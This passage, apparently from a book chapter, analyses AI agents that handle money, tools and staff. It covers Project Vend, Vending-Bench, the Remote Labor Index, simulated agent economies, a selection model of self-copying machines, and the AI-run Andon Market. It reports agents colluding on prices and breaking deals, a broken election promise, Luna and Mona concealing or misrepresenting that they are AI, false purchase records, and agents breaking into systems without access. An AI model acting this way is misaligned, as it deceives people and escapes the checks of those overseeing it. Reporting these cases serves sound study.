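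Another protocol, x402, is named after a long-neglected code in the rules of the web, 402 "Payment Required". When a program asks a server for data, the server replies with this code and a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed transfer attached, typically of a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar. This suits payments of a few cents from one program to another. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites both protocols as examples of how a machine could authorise and make payments without human involvement, and also points to services that sell model calls and server time for cryptocurrency.

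A payment settles when the money reaches the seller. A card payment gets approval within seconds but often takes days to settle, whereas a transfer from a wallet usually settles within minutes and is then final. Suppose the runners that arrive are 400 millimetres long. If the signed list of goods gives 450, the seller made the mistake, and the workshop can dispute the charge. If the list gives 400, the system ordered the wrong size, and the workshop may have to accept the loss. Signed records help to resolve such disputes, but they can't show that a purchase was wise or even honest. For example, a system with a thief's account number in its memory could pay the thief with a payment that passes every check.

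When many people buy through AI shoppers, errors can affect more than the buyer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that these errors don't affect market prices if each shopper is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But if thousands of instances of one model shared a slight preference for one marketplace, their errors would not be independent or average out to zero.

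### Why money is more than another tool

It is harder to predict what an AI system can do with money than with a mailbox search tool, whose function a programmer can describe in advance. With €500, the system could hire a courier for an afternoon or buy a translation, a lawyer's advice or millions of tokens from a stronger model. Nobody can list all the uses of money in advance, because they depend on what other people are willing to sell, including things they will only start selling next year.

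Money also accumulates, whereas a search tool is the same after a hundred searches. A hundred sales at a profit of €5 each leave the system €500 for something it could not afford at the start. Like memory, money carries the results of past actions forward. But a euro is worth the same whichever model spends it, while a note in memory can be out of date or ambiguous, and a new model may read it differently.

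When a model uses a tool, a poor decision can only damage what the tool reaches. When it has money, it must decide what is worth buying and from whom. If it can't tell a good translation from a bad one, it will buy bad ones.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call a system self-funding when, over some period such as a week,

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

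E[R] is the expected revenue. The costs on the right are for model calls, outside tools, computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

Take a system that does small translation jobs. A client pays $20 for each job that they accept and nothing for the rest, and each attempt costs $4. With an acceptance rate of a, the expected surplus per attempt is 20a − 4, so the system breaks even at a = 20%. Fixed costs raise this. If a server and a platform membership cost $40 a week, a system that makes n attempts a week breaks even when

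n(20a − 4) = 40

With 100 attempts a week, it needs an acceptance rate of 22%. With ten, it needs 40%.

Because the condition is about an average, a system can meet it and still go bankrupt. If clients accept 25% of its attempts, the system makes an average of $1 per attempt before fixed costs. But if it starts with $40, it can afford only ten attempts before it has to be paid, and there is about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that clients reject all ten.

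If the system spends all its revenue on further attempts, each round multiplies its money by the ratio of revenue to cost, 20a/4, where a is the acceptance rate. This ratio is like the multiplication factor k in a nuclear chain reaction. After 50 rounds, a system with 19% acceptance (a ratio of 0.95) has about 8% of its money left, while one with 21% acceptance (a ratio of 1.05) has more than 11 times what it started with, if there are enough jobs.

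### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test with real customers. For about a month, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. It had an opening balance, web search and a place to keep notes, and it messaged customers on Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and played the wholesaler.

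The shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers easily, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk, but it missed chances to make a profit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Its biggest loss came from selling tungsten cubes, which staff had started ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

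Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of the agents running its shops had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. One agent had offered customers "Happy Hour" credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms.

The second phase of the experiment, described in a December 2025 follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a human checked every purchase. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

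Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Cash also made an arithmetic error in one message, reporting revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but giving the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

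The agents also nearly signed a contract to lock in a price for onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers. A shop can sell goods at a profit and still lose money after the cost of that labour and the model calls. Many of the customers were Anthropic staff trying to trick the agents, which probably made the results worse than they would have been in an ordinary office. A later AI-run shop in San Francisco hired human staff.

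Simulation allows longer runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent must manage stock, set prices, pay daily fees and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would bring in about $63,000 over the year.

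In a version with competition, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is not directly comparable with the $63,000, because the rivals shared customers. The models began coordinating their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of price-fixing by software outside simulations, at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

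### Freelance work

Freelance work can be entirely digital, so it is a more natural way for an AI system to cover its running costs than running a shop. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how much of this work AI agents can do. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project paid $632.60 and took a human 28.9 hours, while the medians were $200 and 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share that a reasonable client would accept as at least as good.

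The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark launched. Under eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, slightly below the 16.1% that The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had reported. The Center for AI Safety also set a spending limit for each project, high enough that most projects finished within it. This makes a rough test of the break-even condition possible, if we multiply each model's automation rate by the average pay of $632.60:

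| Model | Automation rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

These figures are closer to break-even than an automation rate of 15.8% might suggest, and actual spending was often below the limit. But the calculation assumes that the accepted projects paid as much as the average project, and a few expensive projects raise that average. If Fable 5 mostly succeeded on projects near the median of $200, its expected pay would be only about $32 per attempt. The calculation also assumes that clients would pay an AI system what they paid a human, and would keep hiring it despite rejecting its work five times out of six.

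A system could avoid that reputation by submitting only its good work, but it would have to recognise which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on older models and then tested it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Even if it accepted everything the humans did, nearly two-thirds of the work it accepted would have been below their standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and malformed, which a judge would miss without opening the 3D file.

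The benchmark leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, so it doesn't test whether a system can find work, agree on a price or respond when a client changes their mind. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital job. A system that has to pay its own bills would also have to cover the cost of the work these benchmarks leave out.

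### Agents that stop when the money runs out

Claudius could keep running after it lost money. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested agents that could continue only while they had a positive balance. The study ran 24 simulated worlds for 25 days, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of "energy" and spent 3 a day plus 0.08 for each model call. Three computer-security puzzles a day were worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only correct solutions created new energy. The agents could send messages, hold elections and transfer energy to each other, but Zhang and Shang gave them no instructions about how to trade.

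In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. At the set prices, their upkeep and 18,349 model calls cost about 3,840 units. Their earnings covered about a quarter of this, and they used up their starting balances to cover the rest. The average agent lasted 11 days. The three daily puzzles paid 70 units and six agents cost about 29 units a day to run, so the available work could have supported everyone, but the agents solved too few puzzles.

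Agents in these worlds also helped each other, making 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to an agent that couldn't otherwise have paid its next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient was still running after the charge. Some transfers were loans that the borrower repaid. In a separate world with no paid work, the agents talked and voted but made no transfers.

Control over work was also a form of wealth. In half of the 12 worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In the other half, they held the same elections, but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders who assigned the puzzles increased inequality by 0.085 on a scale that combines access to work with energy balances (p = 0.025), though they also left fewer days' work unassigned. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its vote. After winning, it gave the puzzles to others, and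 it later admitted breaking the promise.

Zhang and Shang then changed the rules in smaller groups of four worlds. Deleting the instruction to survive made little difference. When they made energy purely symbolic, so that agents kept running at zero, transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to one, though agents still promised work and held contested elections. The agents' behaviour evidently depended much more on the practical effect of their energy balance than on how the instructions described it.

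The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had so few worlds. The agents may also have been reproducing patterns from human writing about debt and elections. Hadfield and Koh note that language models have learned from economics textbooks, so textbook behaviour from them is weak evidence that scarcity alone produced it. This may not matter much to a client or a lender, since a loan an agent makes by imitation still changes who can act the next day.

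### Is a self-funding system different in kind?

Qu and colleagues argue that a system enters a "qualitatively different regime" once it can earn money and spend it on computing and tools, because it no longer depends on any single user to keep running.

Covering its running costs can't be enough to make an AI system a new kind of agent, because many familiar things do the same. A website can cover its hosting with advertising, and a vending machine can earn back the cost of its stock and electricity. If advertising rates fall, the website can't switch to translation, but a general-purpose AI system with money might, and it could buy a dictionary and hire a proofreader to help. If such a system is a new kind of agent, that is because it combines a surplus with the ability to plan how to use it, and neither would be enough alone.

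The claim is more convincing as a claim about crossing the break-even point. Until a system breaks even, somebody has to keep paying for it, and each bill prompts them to ask whether it is still worth the money. Once it covers its own costs, the owner can still ask, but nothing prompts her to. A system that drifted from its goal or accumulated false memories could then run for longer before anyone looked, as long as the errors didn't hurt its sales.

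A self-funding system would also come a little closer to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' strict definition of agency, because losing a client would threaten its continued operation. But unlike a starved bacterium, it could start again once someone topped up the account.

There is little evidence that any system has consistently earned enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour. Running an agent continuously at that price would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the blogging income for other expenses. But this calculation combines figures for two different systems, and the revenue figure comes from a social media post about a single week. Other agents with their own wallets have mostly depended on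 issuing meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes), which Qu and colleagues consider a fragile source of income.

They concede that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves over long periods. They reply that a system needs only one profitable niche, or occasional profitable periods, and that running costs keep falling. This is reasonable, though a system that earns only occasionally needs reserves to cover the gaps. The poor results from 2025 may also not last, since scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen.

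### An economy of self-copying machines

A single AI system that covers its own running costs may be harmless. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask what would happen to a whole economy in which machines with AI software make both consumer goods and more machines.

In their model, H units of hardware and E units of electricity produce F(H, E) units of output. Each unit can be a consumer good or a new piece of hardware. The supply of electricity is fixed at 1, so adding hardware increases output by less and less. Production uses up the hardware, which the economy has to replace, and this leaves people with

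C = F(H, 1) − H

to consume. Software on each machine divides up its output. A machine of type h makes h copies of itself, including the software, and uses any remaining capacity for consumer goods. The efficient type is h = 1, which replaces itself exactly once. If 100 such machines produce 150 units, for instance, 100 units replace the machines and people consume 50.

Suppose a copying error now creates a machine with h = 1.01. In the model, humans have some important advantages over it. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug it. The machine has no plan to deceive or fight anyone. Markets are fully competitive, new firms can enter freely and profits are zero. The outcome depends on how much buyers know about the software.

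If buyers can see each machine's type, the faulty machine's price can fall to zero. Its copies are then worthless, so firms give it less electricity and it never spreads. If buyers can see nothing, the faulty machine gets as much electricity as any other, makes more copies and takes over. These two results are fairly intuitive. The surprising one concerns buyers who see a noisy signal of how many machines a machine has produced,

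S = h + X

where X is a random error between −a and a. A signal above 1 + a reveals a faulty machine. Suppose the market destroys all the copies from any machine with such a signal. A machine of type h then still leaves, on average,

h · G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. If this exceeds 1 for some h, that type spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that it always does for some h slightly above 1. The gain from extra copying is proportional to h − 1, while the chance of detection grows much more slowly at first, because it takes an error near the extreme of its range to reveal a small excess.

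Suppose, for example, that the errors have a triangular distribution, peaking at zero and falling to nothing at ±0.1. A machine that makes 10% too many copies gets caught half the time and leaves 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 surviving copies, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many gets caught only 0.5% of the time and leaves 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005, so its line doubles in about 140 generations.

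The same argument applies to the next slight increase in h, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only machines. Each machine gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and humans consume nothing. This holds for any imperfect signal, however precise.

This result doesn't cover how quickly the stable outcome arrives. If monitoring in the example were ten times as precise, with errors between −0.01 and 0.01, the fastest-growing faulty type would take up to about 14,000 generations to double. The only stable outcome can therefore be so far off that people have plenty of time to replace the software. The model doesn't allow for replacing it, because humans in the model can price machines and unplug them but can't modify them.

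The proof also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of X is continuous, so errors become gradually rarer towards the edge of their range. If errors were spread evenly between −a and a, even a slight excess would carry a substantial risk of detection. For any a below 0.5, that risk would outweigh the gain, and a market that destroyed every exposed copy could keep the faulty machines out. Real monitoring errors probably become rarer gradually too, but an inspector who looks for small excesses might change this.

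*The Selfish Machine* questions the comparison with natural selection. It argues that people with foresight can select AI systems for docility, as breeders have done with animals, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish traits. It accepts that systems that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. Ely and Szentes can answer that the buyers in their model also want efficient machines, and fail to get them only because they can't identify them perfectly. Breeders can't identify the best animals perfectly either, but a cow that produces slightly too little milk doesn't have more calves as a result.

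Human responses could also slow the spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes these responses in a model of AI reproduction and stresses that instances with the same weights can fail together. Suppose one line of systems triples every year, but each year has a 10% chance of an incident that makes customers abandon the whole line. Its expected growth is very high, but its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Over long periods, selection would favour a line that grew more slowly and avoided such incidents.

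### Competition and sponsors

Anyone can copy a profitable system, or at least rent the same model. If a system makes a dollar on each translation, others will offer the same service for less until the profit is gone.

Data from freelance markets partly support this objection. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than 2.2 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026,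 but average income per contract fell by 13%. If the translation system's $20 fee also fell by 13%, to $17.40, clients would have to accept 23% of its $4 attempts for it to cover their cost.

Prices aren't falling everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Simple jobs may be getting cheaper while clients pay more for complicated ones. Self-funding systems would probably start with the simple jobs.

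However, competition does more to stop a system growing rich than to stop it covering its costs. It tends to push prices down to the costs of the cheapest supplier, which still breaks even. In the Ely and Szentes model, the faulty machines spread even though profits are always zero. The objection is therefore weaker against a large population of systems that each barely cover their costs. Korinek (2018) even argues in *Artificially Intelligent Agents* that an economy made up only of machines is feasible.

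A different objection is that a system depends on people even when it doesn't need their money. Someone has to open its bank account and pass the identity check. Freelance platforms require a named person behind a profile, and the companies that rent out models and servers can refuse a customer. Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank, but a wallet is useful only as far as clients will pay into it and suppliers will accept the currency. This objection is strong for now, since Claudius couldn't buy a can of soda without a human even in the more successful phase of Project Vend.

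A sponsor can also take the surplus. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which a developer shares a wallet with the system, or lets it keep enough for its running costs and collects part of the rest. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent wallets because developers profit from them. Under such an arrangement, the system never accumulates much, whoever legally owns the balance, but the sponsor has a steady income and therefore a good reason to start a second system.

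## Tools and physical activity

The money in an AI system's account and the plans in its memory have no effect until the system uses a tool to spend the money or carry out the plans. Tools connect a model's output to other computers, and through them to drivers, shop assistants and machines.

### From a tool call to an event

Suppose the workshop's system orders the 200 drawer runners. The scaffold turns the model's tool call into a request to the supplier's server and attaches a credential that identifies the workshop. The server checks the credential and the stock, adds a row to its database and replies with an order number, which the scaffold copies into the context. That afternoon a warehouse worker reads the row on a screen and takes a box off a shelf. A van delivers it the next day.

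The model gets evidence only about the early part of this chain. The order number shows that the row exists, but the shelf might be empty. If the connection fails after the server adds the row but before the reply arrives, the scaffold gets an error message even though the row exists, and a model that tries again will order 400 runners. Programmers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number, as long as the supplier's server ignores a second request with the same number.

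A system can also lose track of which tool calls it has made. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked Vendo, an agent from Andon Labs, to buy supplies for a conference. Dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Comparing its notes with the sellers' records would have exposed the problem earlier.

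### What someone can undo

Some tool calls only read data. Looking up an order doesn't change it, so a mistaken lookup usually wastes only a few tokens. Reading isn't always harmless, though, because a web search reveals the query to the search company, and the page it returns may contain text planted to manipulate the AI system.

Other calls make changes that the workshop can easily undo, such as editing a price in its catalogue or a draft email. It cannot undo sending the email, transferring stablecoins to a thief, or sawing an oak board 50 millimetres too short.

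Many actions fall between these, because undoing them takes time, money or someone else's cooperation. The workshop might be able to cancel the order for runners for free until the supplier packs them. After that, it might be able to return them for the price of postage, until a carpenter screws them into drawers. A mistake in a staff rota is easy to correct on Thursday, but if nobody has corrected it by Saturday morning, the shop stays shut and the day's customers go elsewhere.

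The owner can have the scaffold hold irreversible actions until she approves them. Suppose 2% of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses €600, and a check takes two minutes of her time, which she values at €30 an hour. The check costs €1 and saves €12 on average, if it catches every error. If a wrong order would lose only €20, the check saves 40 cents on average, which is less than it costs. These limits apply to the tools she has connected, and they may not stop an agent that finds a way around them. In 2026 some agents broke into outside systems that nobody had given them access to.

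### How long agents can work, and how reliably

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran each model on the same tasks several times. They then fitted a curve to the model's success rate, which we can write as

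P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. It may finish in ten minutes, or fail in two.

The horizon is much shorter at 80% success. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR has since revised its tasks and newer models do better, so the gap between the two figures is now more informative than the figures themselves. They give a b of about 0.58, for which the curve predicts 71% success on tasks that take a person an hour. The curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, though the data can't support an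 estimate that far out. Still, a model with a 50% horizon of several hours can fail often on short tasks.

Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task might explain much of the decline. In that case the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was less than a third of that, so some short tasks are probably hard for the model for reasons other than length.

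Whether 80% is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the job succeeds 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). But if the system notices each failure and can undo it, three independent tries raise the success rate of each task to 99.2% and of the job to 92%. This works well for software, where a failed test is easy to notice and old code is easy to restore. An agent that has sent the wrong email to 300 customers can't undo the mistake. Retries by the same model also aren't fully independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

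METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they mostly don't involve other people. A high score on these software tasks is therefore only indirect evidence of how well an agent would run a shop, where suppliers may not reply and staff may not turn up.

### Empowerment

Time horizons measure what a system can finish. A different question is how much its actions can affect in the first place. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of this in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*:

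E = max I(A; S), over all p(a)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterward. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the agent's possible actions. In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of a channel, which here runs from the agent's actions through the world and back to its sensors.

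Without noise, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose the workshop's system can order drawer runners in eight lengths, and a delivery record always shows which length arrived. The system's empowerment is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it can also choose among four suppliers that all stock every length, and the record also shows the supplier, there are 8 × 4 = 32 outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

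The extra two bits require the choices to be independent. If one supplier stocks only two of the lengths, there are 26 possible outcomes, or 4.7 bits. If the record doesn't name the supplier, the choice of supplier adds nothing and the total stays at 3 bits. Noise also lowers the total. A choice between two products carries 1 bit if the supplier always sends the right one, but only about 0.53 bits if it sends the wrong one 10% of the time.

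Empowerment's biggest omission is the stakes of a choice. Choosing among 32 shades of paint for a stool counts as 5 bits, while choosing whether to cut off a hospital's electricity counts as 1. Empowerment also excludes effects the agent never observes, such as its pollution of a river whose water it doesn't measure. It doesn't depend on whether the agent can tell good outcomes from bad ones. It partly captures irreversibility, since an agent that spends its whole balance on candles has fewer options afterward, but it counts only the agent's own lost options, not anyone else's.

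Nobody can list all of a language-model agent's possible actions, because almost any text can be one. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a quantity related to empowerment from records of an agent's interactions. This quantity is based on the actions the agent actually takes, not on the best possible distribution of actions. In language games and web-browsing tasks, the estimates correlated strongly with average task performance. They also varied with the size of the model, the length of its memory and whether it reasoned step by step.

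Estimating an agent's options in this way could help with monitoring, because it needs no list of the agent's goals and could flag when an agent gains many new options. However, the estimate will be low for an agent that has a powerful tool but hasn't used it yet, and an overseer may especially want to know about such an agent.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to the user instead. It trains a coding assistant to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a user study, 18 participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time. Neither paper estimates the empowerment of an agent with staff and a bank account.

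### Goods, machines and people

An embedded system without a body can have physical effects by ordering goods, controlling machines or paying people.

Ordering is the easiest of these, because online shops already turn text into deliveries. The difficulty is knowing what the place needs. In 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that they would explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, to stop fresh ones from spoiling. Both tool calls succeeded, even though the purchases were mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas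 displayed such purchases.

A system can control a machine directly only if the machine accepts instructions from a program. Many door locks, thermostats and computer-controlled saws do, but much ordinary equipment doesn't. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson joked at a Fortune conference that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no interface through which software could operate one.

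People can operate the coffee maker, and they can also do jobs nobody listed in advance, which makes hiring them much more flexible than adding another tool. But a message to an employee is a request, which they can misunderstand or ignore, whereas a command to a thermostat normally takes effect.

### Andon Market

The fullest public test of an AI system that manages people is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that opened on April 10, 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its task was to make a profit. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, so covering it would require sales or outside help.

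Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that summarised a Bloomberg report. Luna's answers in a Sherwood News interview listed Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout and Gusto for staff administration among its connected tools, but agents can be wrong about their own set-up.

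Luna advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. Soha's *AI trong kinh doanh*, a Vietnamese report, describes 5-to-15-minute phone interviews in which Luna did most of the talking. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, although Andon Labs had thought they would be ideal. About half of the people it interviewed got an offer.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. According to Observer, it told an Andon Labs employee that doing so at the outset "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Soha reports that it always disclosed this when asked directly. Mona went further in Stockholm and posed as an Andon Labs employee in an application for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials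 to give priority to a human.

Observer reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports three: a man paid $24 an hour and two women paid $22. Luna attributed the difference in pay to the man's greater experience. Luna selected the staff, but Andon Labs formally employs all of them and guarantees their pay.

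On the Saturday after the shop opened, no one came to work because Luna had got the schedule wrong. It messaged the staff and persuaded one person to come in for the afternoon. Later in April, scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept buying candles. It also drew its smiley-face logo differently each time, and on some printed goods the face was just a plain circle.

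#### The dismissal

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, the AI manager, handled a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual step. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

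*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". Barmann suspects that the humans led Luna to its decision. The prompt stated the question and pointed to the rule, so the case is weak evidence that Luna would have dismissed anyone unaided. It is better evidence about memory, because the rule had no effect on Luna's daily management of the worker once Luna stopped retrieving it.

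Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the experiment didn't show an AI manager to be more ruthless. But he worries that developers are training newer models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. Luna quickly recommended a replacement, a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the qualifications.

#### Sales and losses

By late April the shop had lost $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports Luna's claim that the shop could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In May Luna estimated that the shop had monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, and that it needed to take in about $500 a day, roughly twice its actual sales.

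In mid-September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who had found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of the model calls. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Between late April and mid-September the balance fell by about $27,000, or $6,000 a month, which is less than the rent. If sales didn't cover the model calls, rent and wages alone would have reduced the balance by more than that, so someone else must have been paying part of the bill. An employee, Felix Johnson, told Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* that the shop's backers would cover its rent and operations for three years.

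We can't infer much from these losses about how an AI manager compares with a human one, because there was no human-run shop with the same budget and location. Many new shops lose money in their first months. Requiring customers to buy through Luna must also have reduced sales. When the SFGate reporter picked up a telephone receiver to pay for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The founders had left off price tags so that customers would have to talk to the agent, which was useful for the experiment but bad for sales. Visitors drawn by the publicity would have increased sales.

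### What stayed with people

Petersson has described the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers, but NBC News reported that staff at Andon Labs set up Luna's bank and email accounts, gave it initial instructions and continued to approve significant purchases. Petersson told NBC, however, that Luna had "full financial autonomy" below a cap of $100,000.

| | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
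| Premises | Chose the design, found painters and a muralist | Signed the lease, helped with permits, did the painting |
| Money | Chose stock and prices, paid by card | Opened the accounts, approved significant purchases |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed, selected, set shifts | Employed the workers, settled pay for cancelled shifts, reviewed and carried out the dismissal |
| Shop floor | Took payments, watched through cameras, messaged staff | Opened the shop, filled shelves, greeted customers, guarded against theft |

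Most of the decisions in the right-hand column were rare but important. Luna made many more decisions than its supervisors, but a person took over wherever a mistake could have created a long-term liability or led to someone losing their job. Counting decisions would therefore overstate Luna's independence.

The staff also used judgment beyond their job descriptions. Johnson told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked for someone to remove it. It also asked a clerk to check things in the back, but he sometimes ignored the request because that would have left the sales floor unattended. The same clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

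Luna could detect some problems in the room but depended on an employee to know which ones were real. An employee who followed every instruction would have made the shop worse, which is a problem for any plan to replace the staff with machines that simply obey.

### Hiring people for errands

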